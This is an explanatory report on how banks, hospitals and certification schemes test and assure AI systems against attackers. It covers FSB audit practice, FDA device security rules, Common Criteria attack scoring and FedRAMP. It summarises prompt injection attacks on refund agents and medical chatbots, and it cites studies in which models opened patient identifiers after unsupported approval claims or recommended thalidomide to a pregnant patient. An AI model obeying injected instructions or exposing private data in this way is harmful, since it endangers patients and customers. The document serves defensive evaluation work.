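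The FSB expects contracts with suppliers to provide rights of access, audit and information. It accepts independent auditors and *pooled audits*, in which several institutions audit one supplier together. Some large international banks ask vendors for standard disclosures, sometimes called "AI cards", and decide what to do when a card is incomplete. They also read vendors' release notes to catch AI features nobody at the bank has approved. For example, a vendor could add an AI assistant to an ordinary payments product in a routine update, and no test plan would cover it.

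The FSB treats certificates, such as ISO/IEC 42001, as evidence about how a supplier governs its AI, and describes the audit behind that certificate as a layer of independent validation. It also warns that certificates, model cards and similar tools are generally not tailored to finance. A model card may cover how the developer built a model but not how a bank can connect it safely to a payment system.

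The FSB's practices leave the hardest decisions to the bank, including how many attempts testers should make, how skilled they must be and what counts as a pass. The FSB's definition of red teaming also mentions working with the AI's developers, which wouldn't satisfy a bank that wants independent evidence. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB didn't develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help. According to Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the practices are still likely to influence supervisors even though they aren't binding.

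National supervisors are adding their own examples. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects good and poor practice from its supervision and from AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support. Such trials show how a system treats ordinary customers, but they test how it handles thieves only if someone also attacks it.

### What respondents asked for

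The FSB (2026) published responses from banking and insurance associations, AI companies and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), said in its response that its members appreciated the FSB's leadership.

The FSB deliberately avoided a prescriptive approach, which leaves room for test methods to change. A detailed rule written in 2025 might have required a fixed set of known attacks, and banks would now be paying for a test that newer models pass easily. But with only principles to follow, each bank can also decide for itself what counts as red teaming.

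Some respondents wanted controls that an examiner could check. Stephen T, who responded as an individual, proposed that firms measure and test how quickly they can shut down a high-risk agent. Each firm would limit the time between deciding to shut an agent down and fully deactivating it. The shutdown would have to cancel the agent's logins, open sessions and tool access, as well as any credentials it had passed to other agents. Firms would rehearse this as they rehearse the loss of a data centre.

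It's a good proposal because a supervisor can time the rehearsal without knowing how the model works. The time also matters. If an attacker has the refund agent paying ten £100 refunds a minute, a shutdown that takes half an hour costs £30,000. The loss could be larger if the agent's access token still works after somebody presses the button. The test would complement red teaming because it starts from a successful attack and measures what happens next.

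AIUC asked for common measures of exposure to highly autonomous or widely shared systems and a standard way to classify incidents and near misses. Each record would include how the firm detected the problem, how long that took, which suppliers were involved and which control limited the loss. Banks could use these records to check whether red teams find the weaknesses that criminals later exploit. A bank can currently compare a test report only with its own incidents, which may be too few to learn from. As an insurer, AIUC would also find the data valuable for setting prices.

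### When a large model provider refuses an audit

The bank has a contract with the refund agent's vendor, but not with the company that developed the model. That company may have thousands of customers and may not want to let each one send auditors. It has some good reasons, since separate inspections by every bank would take up its security staff's time, and each would put other customers' data at some risk.

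In the EU, if the agent supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the supplier's contract to give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. The detailed rules extend these rights to the subcontractors behind that function, which may include the model developer. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance, but the bank can't lawfully rely on a developer that refuses all scrutiny for that function. Because the requirements are lighter for less important functions, the subsidiary has an incentive to classify the agent as unimportant, so its supervisor has reason to question that classification.

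A pooled audit is often the most realistic request for a bank to make of a model developer. European banks and insurers have already audited large cloud companies through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, whose members share the work and the findings. A model developer may find it harder to refuse thirty banks asking for one joint audit than a single medium-sized bank. The auditors could check how the developer handles customer data, controls changes to the model and responds to reported jailbreaks. The group would have to agree on a scope, and each member would still have to judge how the findings affect its own agents.

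Existing audit reports and certificates can fill some of the gap. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allowed banks to use them for critical functions, provided the documents covered the right systems and the banks didn't rely on them alone over time. The same caution makes sense for AI, because a report on the developer's office security and access controls won't show whether the agent follows instructions in a receipt.

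The bank can answer that question without auditing the developer. It needs a realistic copy of the agent, permission to attack it and a competent tester. Developers have much less reason to refuse a test than an audit, because nobody enters their premises or sees the model's weights. If the bank can have only one of the two, it should choose the test for an agent that handles refunds. The audit would matter more if the main worry were what the developer does with customers' data, which attacking the agent would not reveal.

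Supervisors can sometimes get access to suppliers that a bank can't. Under DORA, the European authorities can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, then inspect it, demand information from it and fine it daily if it refuses to cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but no specialist AI developer. Buying a model through one of those cloud providers puts part of the supply chain under supervision, although the supervisors may concentrate on outages and security and never test the model. Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. American agencies have long had legal power to examine companies that perform services for banks.

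A bank can't order a designation, but it can report the refusal to its supervisor. Forty complaints about the same developer would show the supervisor how much the financial system depends on a company that it can't examine, though a single complaint may achieve little.

In the meantime, the bank has to limit what the agent can do. It could have the agent draft refunds for staff to approve, or cap refunds at £20 and monitor them closely until it has better evidence. The FSB calls such compensating controls "sub-optimal". The bank should include their cost when it compares this vendor with one whose developer accepts audits. Before signing, it should also work out how staff would handle refunds without the agent. Otherwise it will have little bargaining power if the developer refuses audits again at renewal.

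## How does healthcare handle third-party testing of devices and AI tools?

Suppose an American hospital buys three AI tools. One flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Another listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The third is a chatbot that answers patients' questions on the hospital's website. Attackers could try to manipulate all three, but only the X-ray model is clearly a *medical device*, so only its maker has to show a regulator evidence about security before selling it.

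The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats only some healthcare AI as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

### Which of the three tools are devices?

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software for diagnosing or treating disease is a device, but in 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software, including administrative software and many electronic record systems. It also exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves.

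| Tool | Usual status in the US | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray model | A device, because it analyses an image to help with a diagnosis | Very little, while it has that purpose |
| Note-writing assistant | Usually not a device, because it helps to keep records | Suggesting a diagnosis or a dose that the doctor can't check independently |
| Patient chatbot | Not a device if it gives general information or books appointments | Telling a particular patient what illness they have or which drug to take |

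The exemption for advice covers software for clinicians, not patients. A chatbot that recommends a treatment to a patient is therefore less likely to qualify than a tool that makes the same recommendation to a doctor. Even so, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The note-writing assistant and the chatbot will almost certainly reach the hospital without FDA review.

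Vendors have an incentive to understate what their products do. If a salesperson shows a chatbot diagnosing pneumonia but the contract describes it as "general information only", the hospital should ask which description the vendor will commit to.

### Security evidence for the X-ray model

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers *cyber devices*, which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. In its February 2026 guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so even a USB port can be enough.

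The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after launch, including how it will handle reports from outsiders. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also supply a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a list of the device's software components. These duties apply when a maker submits a device for review, so a device that a hospital bought in 2021 may never have been subject to them.

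Section 524B doesn't mention penetration tests. The FDA recommends them in nonbinding guidance, but a device maker that omits them still has to satisfy the agency's reviewers in some other way.

The recommended evidence starts with a threat model. The FDA advises makers to treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop or replay messages. For the X-ray model, such an attacker might swap two patients' images or suppress an alert. The FDA also advises makers to analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. For an AI product, a corrupted update sent to every hospital would deserve the same attention.

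The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past data, so device makers assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. If a penetration tester can exploit it, the agency expects attackers to get better at doing so during the device's life. Hospitals should read red-team results the same way. They often keep equipment for ten years, and a 1% attack success rate measured in 2026 may be the lowest the product ever has.

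The FDA suggests four kinds of security test.

| Test | What the maker shows | Example for the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Each planned security feature works | Only authorised staff can change the threshold for an alert |
| Threat mitigation | The controls stop the attacks in the threat model | The system rejects an image that someone altered on the network |
| Vulnerability testing | The software copes with malformed inputs, known flaws and combinations of small flaws | Testers send thousands of corrupted image files |
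| Penetration testing | Skilled people tried to find and exploit weaknesses | Testers with access to the hospital network try to change a result |

In a penetration-test report, the device maker should state who did the testing, their expertise, and how independent they were from the device's designers, along with the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. The FDA accepts independent testers from inside the company but says outside testers may sometimes be necessary. If the maker hires outside testers, it should submit their original report so that it can't send a flattering summary instead.

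The maker should also explain any finding it has decided not to fix. If it postpones a repair, it should state when the repair will arrive and whether devices sold before then will get it. The FDA also recommends testing after launch at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year.

These recommendations are more useful to a buyer than most AI standards because they call for the maker to disclose how much effort went into the testing. But they set no minimum for that effort, so a report on a two-day test by one person could cover all five headings, and the FDA's reviewer would have to decide whether the testing was enough.

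### Attacks on the model itself

An attacker may be able to fool the X-ray model without breaking into the system, which a conventional penetration test would miss. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance of January 2025, deals with this more directly. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a device-security company, the draft gives seven examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect:

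- poisoning, where someone corrupts the training data
- inversion or stealing, where someone reconstructs private data or copies the model by querying it
- evasion, where an altered input causes a wrong result
- leakage of sensitive data
- overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new patients
- bias against some groups of patients
- drift, where performance gets worse over time

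The last three can also happen without an attacker. A hospital may see more missed diagnoses because it bought a new scanner or because someone is tampering with its images, and a chart of the model's accuracy won't show which.

Evasion matters most for the X-ray model. An attacker might change an image so slightly that a radiologist notices nothing but the model misses the collapsed lung. Models that read both text and images are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, cited by Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, reports that instructions hidden in text and images made models significantly less accurate at detecting cancer. A conventional X-ray classifier wouldn't obey written instructions, so its testers should concentrate on altered images.

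The AI guidance is still a draft. Finalising it is one of the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft already seems to influence reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about AI security, including data poisoning and access to personal data, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The FDA has also recognised a technical report on the subject, AAMI CR515:2025. A hospital buying a recently cleared device can therefore ask the maker which of these questions the FDA asked and what tests the maker ran in response.

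### Updates without a new submission

Makers improve AI models by retraining them, and a full FDA review of each version would be slow. Under a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the maker describes future changes when it first submits the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) traces the agency's guidance on these plans from December 2024 to the current version, dated 18 August 2025.

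A plan has three parts: a list of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain the X-ray model on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it detects at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a separate set of images. The maker couldn't use that plan to make the model detect broken ribs as well. The guidance has a flowchart and six scenarios showing when a plan is enough. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises makers to include protocols for cybersecurity and monitoring as well as performance, and to implement changes exactly as planned.

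This arrangement works well for accuracy because the maker commits to a test before knowing the result. It may work less well for resistance to attack. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance classes algorithm changes as generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. If such a change needs a submission, the maker can mostly refer to its earlier security plan and summarise what has changed.

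That is reasonable for a new formula in a heart monitor, but doubtful for a neural network. Retraining can change which images fool a model even if the software around it stays the same. The hospital should ask whether the change control plan includes repeating the attack tests, with both old and new attacks, and what result would stop a release.

### Plans for generative AI

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. It includes 26 questions, some about agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is also a priority for the year.

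The law firm Katten describes two of the main ideas. The FDA would set its expectations according to a device's clinical importance and autonomy. It would also assess competence using a process loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. This process could be a good measure of how a chatbot treats honest patients, but it would also need adversarial tests, because medical exams don't test how candidates respond to false instructions inserted into their notes.

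Under another proposal, the company that developed the underlying model could voluntarily file information about it with the FDA, which would keep the information confidential and use it when reviewing devices built on that model. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with a manufacturer of drug capsules that discloses its recipe to the agency but not to the drug company. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, the filing wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

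These files could help when a model developer refuses an audit, as the bank's did, because a regulator would see what the developer won't show to customers. The hospital, however, could learn only that a file existed, not whether the red-team results in it were good.

### The European and British routes

In the European Union, the X-ray model's maker would deal with a *notified body*, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers of the lowest-risk devices mostly certify their own products, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in a higher class and needs assessment by a notified body.

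The notified body audits the maker's quality system, examines technical documentation and issues a certificate. It then audits the maker at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The regulation requires makers to follow the state of the art in information security, and official European guidance lists penetration testing as one way to check this. The notified body mostly reviews evidence from the maker and doesn't have to run its own attacks on the product.

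For many medium-risk devices, the notified body examines the files of only a representative sample of the maker's products, so a device may be certified without its own file being examined. The hospital should ask whether the X-ray model was in the sample. The maker also chooses and pays the notified body, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, although national authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their designation.

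A device that contains AI and needs a notified body generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Once the Act's requirements apply to devices in August 2028, the notified body will check them, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, during its device assessment. The maker can keep one set of technical documents for both laws. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the link between the two laws for medical devices, so a hospital with a long contract should check which rules will apply before it relies on the combined assessment.

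Britain has its own marking for devices, with *approved bodies* doing the job of notified bodies, but it still accepts most devices with a European certificate. It treats the note-writing assistant differently from the United States. In 2025 NHS England advised that tools using generative AI to summarise consultations count as medical devices, of at least the lowest class. Makers can register products in that class without an outside assessment, so classification as a medical device may add little evidence about how well a tool withstands attacks. The NHS's purchasing checklist has been more helpful because it has included a request for suppliers to provide a summary of a recent external penetration test.

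Regulators are trying to align their approaches. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed rules for generative AI in October 2026. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, covers the whole life cycle of AI devices.

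### Tools outside device law

The American hospital has to do most of the checking for the note-writing assistant and the chatbot. The federal privacy law, HIPAA, applies to vendors that handle patients' records on the hospital's behalf. Its security rule requires them to analyse risks and protect the data, but doesn't specifically require a red-team test. In January 2025 the health department proposed requiring a penetration test every year, but the test wouldn't have to include attacks on the AI. Many hospitals also ask vendors to complete security questionnaires or provide a certificate such as HITRUST's.

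The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It recommends standard security measures such as encryption, access controls and regular assessments, but does not require adversarial testing of the AI itself.

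The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification for hospitals. Patients could learn something from the certification about how a hospital manages AI, but the hospital couldn't use it to determine whether a particular vendor's chatbot resists prompt injection. The guidance could still help indirectly, because a hospital that has to list its AI tools and name someone responsible for each will know which ones nobody has tested against attacks.

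Goh and colleagues propose more specific checks. Before launch, the hospital's IT staff would check where the training data and the model came from and whether anyone has tested the model for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A clinical committee would oversee tests of the model's medical reasoning, including on cases typical of that hospital. More senior staff would investigate any model that failed, because a failure at this late stage might be a sign of deliberate tampering.

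Most hospitals can't do some of this. If the vendor rents a model from a large developer, the hospital can't inspect the training data, and no backdoor test can rule out a trigger the testers didn't think of. The measures Goh and colleagues recommend for after launch are more practical. The AI gets only the permissions it needs, a separate check blocks any action outside them, and a person approves important changes. For example, an assistant could draft a patient's discharge instructions and prepare changes to their medication, but a clinician would have to approve the changes before they reached the record.

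### What clinical red teams have found

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing a tool that hospitals are now buying. The researchers ran 374,000 trials with five models working as medical agents on synthetic patient records. The main tasks needed clinical information but no names or other identifiers, though each agent could use a tool that returned identifiers. The researchers planted unique invented strings in the records that they could recognise later. They varied how strict the agent's instructions were and how the user made the request.

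Claude Opus 4.8 never opened the identifiers unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 did so in 21% of trials under the loosest instructions, but not at all under the two strictest levels. The other three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 11% to 38% of trials on average, and in 1% to 7% under the strictest instructions. In about half or more of the cases under the strictest instructions, the planted strings never appeared in the answer, so a tester who read only the agent's replies would have missed them.

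The most effective approach was for the user to claim, without support, that someone had approved the access. Under all but the loosest instructions, this got the three weaker models to open identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with about 1% or less for a direct request. In tests on DeepSeek's model, a rule that blocked the tool for tasks that didn't need it nearly eliminated the problem and blocked no necessary lookups. This was a best case, because the rule used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed the data. Stricter instructions can also make a model skip necessary lookups. At one level of instruction, Opus 4.8 skipped 15% of them.

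The study didn't test instructions hidden in records, and it tried only one wording of each attack on the two best models, so those models' clean results don't cover every risk a hospital should worry about. The study also applied a stricter standard than the law, which exempts treatment from the rule limiting access to the minimum necessary data.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injection in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open. They created 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice. They ran each scenario on three small commercial models, three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 six-turn conversations. The attacks added hidden instructions, sometimes with invented medical evidence, to the patient's message.

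The attacked models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In one scenario, two of the models recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient every time. The patient then asked about safety, but the bad recommendation persisted to the end in 69% of attacked conversations.

The researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario five times each on larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed four times. Five attempts per model are too few for a precise failure rate, and all these models are more than a year old. Newer models resist injection much better in general tests.

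A test's value also depends on what the attacker is assumed to control. In the tests on larger models, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the chatbot. An attacker with that much control could probably also replace the chatbot's reply on the screen, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. A hospital should therefore test attacks that arrive by other routes, such as documents patients upload or web pages the chatbot reads.

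A third study, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models, mostly from 2025, with automated agents that changed their approach after each reply. The models had a median score of 86% on an exam-style benchmark. The researchers then altered questions that each model had answered correctly, over up to five rounds, for example by adding irrelevant stories or reversing what the question asked. The models got a median of 94% of these questions wrong. The best model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

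These are rates per question after several attempts, but they show that an exam score is poor evidence of reliability under pressure. The privacy results are more worrying for a buyer because the failures required no clever attack. The researchers wrote 81 requests that a model could fulfil only by breaking privacy law, and the models complied with 86% of them on average. Telling the models to follow HIPAA and its European counterpart reduced the rate only to 67%.

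In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to write 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses from four versions of ChatGPT to be inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. In one case, GPT-4 complied when a doctor asked for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of the patient's office.

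GPT-3.5 had the highest overall failure rate, at 25.8%, but newer versions failed on 81 prompts that it had handled properly. Part of this may be chance, because each version answered each prompt only once and each prompt gave several newer versions a chance to fail. The result is still a good reason to repeat old tests after an update. Most prompts came from someone playing an ordinary clinician, so the study is better evidence about careless use than about deliberate attacks.

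*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, compared seven models. It found that all of them, including those best at diagnosis, were substantially vulnerable when researchers tried to make them produce medical disinformation.

None of these studies tested attacks on a finished hospital product, so a hospital can use them to decide what to test but not to judge a chatbot it is about to buy.

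### What the hospital can see

The FDA may have read a detailed penetration-test report on the X-ray model, but the hospital normally can't get it from the agency. If the hospital files a freedom-of-information request, the FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before it releases documents.

| Evidence | Can the hospital see it? | What it shows about attacks |
|---|---|---|
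| FDA's public summary of a cleared device | Yes | Usually little, since it concentrates on intended use and performance |
| Threat model and penetration-test reports | Only if the maker shares them | How hard the testers tried and what they found |
| Security instructions and SBOM | Normally, as a customer | Which connections need protection, and which components have known flaws |
| Change control plan | Usually a summary | Which updates may arrive without a new FDA review |
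| European certificate | Yes, but not the full assessment behind it | That a notified body assessed the maker, and perhaps this product |
| Red-team report on the note-writing assistant or chatbot | Only if one exists and the vendor shares it | The most direct evidence about these two tools |
| Hospital's own access logs | Yes | Which records the AI opened, if the logs are detailed enough |

Device makers often report security information on a standard form called MDS2, which lets hospitals compare products. The FDA suggests that makers also explain how the device records security events and when support will end. This information helps hospitals run the device safely, but a maker can describe its defences accurately without revealing that testers got past them. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices includes an example of a public summary with a model card, which could give the public more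 information about the model.

For the X-ray model, the hospital should ask the maker for the penetration-test report it sent to the FDA. If the maker refuses, FDA clearance still provides some assurance because a regulator was able to examine the evidence, though less than the hospital would get from having its own specialist read the report.

Regulators may not have reviewed the other two tools at all. These tools are also the most exposed to jailbreaks and prompt injection, because they take in free text from patients and other outsiders. The hospital should spend most of its testing budget on them and require a full red-team report before either tool can access real records.

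A hospital can also run a simple test itself. Staff could add twenty invented patients, each with a unique identifier, to a test copy of the record system, then give the note-writing assistant tasks that don't involve those patients. If the access log shows that the assistant opened their records, the hospital has found a fault that might never appear in a transcript.

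## How do security certification schemes test products against attackers?

For decades, makers of smart cards, firewalls and cloud services have paid outside laboratories to examine and attack their products, because many governments and banks won't buy them without a certificate. The largest product scheme, Common Criteria, also defines how strong an attacker the product must resist, which the AI standards don't specify.

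### From security target to certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its current edition has the same content as ISO/IEC 15408:2022, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

If the refund agent's vendor wanted a certificate, it would first write a *security target*. This document defines the exact product, the threats it must resist, its security functions and the vendor's assumptions about how customers will use it. Vendors of common types of product often follow a *protection profile*, a set of requirements experts have written for that type.

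A certificate's usefulness depends on the assumptions in its security target. If the vendor assumes that staff check every receipt before the agent reads it, the laboratory has little reason to hide instructions in receipts, and the agent could be certified despite the weakness in Finding 3. A bank should therefore read the assumptions before it looks at the level on the certificate.

Next, the vendor hires a laboratory licensed under a national scheme. The evaluators study the product's design and instructions, repeat some of the vendor's tests and then attack the product. Their manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), tells them not to reveal in advance exactly which evidence they will sample and, ideally, to have someone else pick the sample. The bank could use both rules when it asks a vendor to repeat selected tests.

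The national certification body supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and decides whether to issue the certificate. This gives the laboratory a reason to be careful even though the vendor pays it. Evidence can become outdated during the review, so the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed since the last one.

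Other countries may accept the certificate. More than 30 belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which generally covers only the lower levels of evaluation unless the product follows an internationally agreed profile. Some European countries have an older agreement that also covers higher levels.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the EU's own version, EUCC, which uses the Common Criteria method and replaces separate national schemes. A certificate is valid across the EU, normally for up to five years, and vendors can't certify themselves. EUCC has two assurance levels, *substantial* and *high*, which depend on how strong an attacker the product has to resist.

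### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators measure the effort an attack needs, called its *attack potential*, by adding points for five factors. The table gives the points in CEM:2022 and applies them to two invented attacks. The first is the receipt attack on the original refund agent, and the second gets past stronger filters on a later version.

| Factor | Points | First attack | Second attack |
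|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month up to six, and 19 beyond that | Two days: 1 | Three weeks: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | Knows how agents read documents: 3 | Expert in attacking AI: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public: 0 | Filter description shared in confidence: 3 |
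| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: attack impossible | Less than a day of access: 1 | Three weeks of access: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | A phone: 0 | A purpose-built attack program: 4 |
| Total | | 5 | 21 |

The evaluator then compares the total with the product's vulnerability-analysis level. There are five, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

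| Level | How evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | A successful attack means failure if it scores | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search public sources | Basic | 9 or less | Substantial |
| 2 | Also do their own unstructured analysis | Basic | 9 or less | Substantial |
| 3 | Concentrate on parts of the design that worry them | Enhanced-basic | 13 or less | High |
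| 4 | Follow a planned method through all the design evidence | Moderate | 19 or less | High |
| 5 | Use the same approach against a stronger attacker | High | 24 or less | High |

The refund agent would fail at every level if a 5-point attack succeeded against it. One successful attack below the limit is enough to fail a product, so the vendor couldn't offset it with hundreds of unsuccessful attempts, as it could if the test measured an attack success rate.

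The 21-point attack would make the agent fail only at level 5. Evaluators working at level 2 might never try it, because the Swedish body's note confirms that they aren't expected to test weaknesses that require a stronger attacker than the one defined for their level. If they know of such a weakness, they can record it as a *residual vulnerability* and still pass the product. A bank should therefore ask for the list of residual vulnerabilities as well as the certificate.

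The lower levels would also suit AI poorly because evaluators at levels 1 and 2 needn't know about attacks described only in conference papers or university theses. At level 3 and above, their search should include these sources. Researchers publish many attacks on language models in papers first, so a level 2 evaluation of an AI agent could miss many attacks that attackers can easily read about.

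Vendors advertise an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7, more often than a vulnerability-analysis level. Each EAL is a package of checks that also covers documentation and development practices. EAL4, for example, normally includes vulnerability analysis at level 3. The bank should ask for the vulnerability-analysis level, since it gives more information about the attacks used in testing.

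The scoring gives buyers and testers a common way to describe how much effort an attack takes. A bank could require in its test plan that the refund agent resist every attack scoring below 14 points, and testers would know that an attack by a proficient fraudster with a week to spare falls well within that range. The scores are rough, however, and Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

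### When success is a matter of chance

Evaluators can account for some kinds of luck by converting the chance of success into time. In an example from CEM:2022, an attacker guesses a PIN of at least four digits. The rules for choosing a PIN leave 5,026 possibilities in the worst case, and the terminal allows 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours. The attack scores so few points that the PIN offers almost no protection.

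The same conversion gives odd results for prompt injection. Suppose a script sends the refund agent one malicious receipt a minute. If one in 200 works, the attacker waits 200 minutes on average, which earns 0 points for time. If the vendor makes the agent fifty times more resistant, so that only one in 10,000 works, the average wait rises to just under a week, which earns only 1 point.

Limiting repetition would change the score far more. If the bank blocked an account after five suspicious receipts, the attacker would need about 40 accounts on average to succeed against the weaker agent and 2,000 against the stronger one. CEM:2022 counts copies of a product, but if an evaluator treated accounts the same way, the attack on the weaker agent would get 4 points for opportunity and the attack on the stronger one would get 10. Blocking accounts is also much easier for the bank than making a model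 fifty times as resistant, though it wouldn't stop an outsider who spreads the attack over honest customers' receipts.

The evaluators also have to notice that an attack works, because they compare only successful attacks with the limit. If they try the one-in-200 attack only 50 times, it will probably fail every time, and they may wrongly classify it as unsuccessful. The scoring rules don't set a number of repetitions. Their basic model excludes "unlikely chance occurrences", though an evaluator may use such occurrences to justify a different rating. Two competent laboratories could therefore disagree about the same attack on the same agent.

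Text attacks are also unusually easy to copy. The 21-point attack took an expert three weeks, but once its wording is on the internet, a layman with a phone could use it in an afternoon, which would score about 1 point. Common Criteria accounts for freely available tools reducing the expertise an attacker needs, but the problem is more severe for a language model, because the tool may be a paragraph that anyone can paste. European smart-card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, then add the two. For AI, it would make sense to report both scores and give more weight to the one for repeating the attack.

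Nor do the points measure harm. An attack that steals £100 and one that exposes every customer's balance can have the same score.

### How FedRAMP tests cloud services

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking cloud services that federal agencies want to use. Agencies can reuse each other's evidence, so a provider doesn't need a full review for every customer. The programme checks whether a provider has adequate security measures and keeps them working, but it doesn't score attacks.

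Providers can currently qualify in two ways. The older one, Rev5, follows NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The newer one, 20x, uses *key security indicators*, security outcomes that a provider should be able to demonstrate mostly by automated checks. Class A certificates are for pilots, and Classes B, C and D are for services where a breach would do progressively more harm.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an outside assessor to examine each Class B, C or D service at least once a year. FedRAMP must recognise the assessor, and has traditionally required accreditation as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020. Assessors have to examine the security measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and can't rely on documents and screenshots. If the refund agent were a government service, assessors would have to see the payment limit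 working as well as read the vendor's description of it.

For Rev5 services, the yearly assessment must cover penetration testing in Class B, and independent testers and red-team exercises in Classes C and D. That may not mean a new test every year. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* now places penetration testing under the rules for detecting vulnerabilities, which list it as one of several techniques and set no frequency for it. The older rule required a test every year. An agency should therefore check the dates of both the last penetration test and the last assessment.

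Between assessments, providers must keep looking for and fixing weaknesses. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets new rules that apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. For the most damaging flaws that attackers can reach from the internet and probably exploit, it recommends action within four days in Class B, two days in Class C and 12 hours in Class D. A provider can meet the deadline by reducing the harm first and making a permanent repair later. For the refund agent, this could mean switching off the refund tool the same day.

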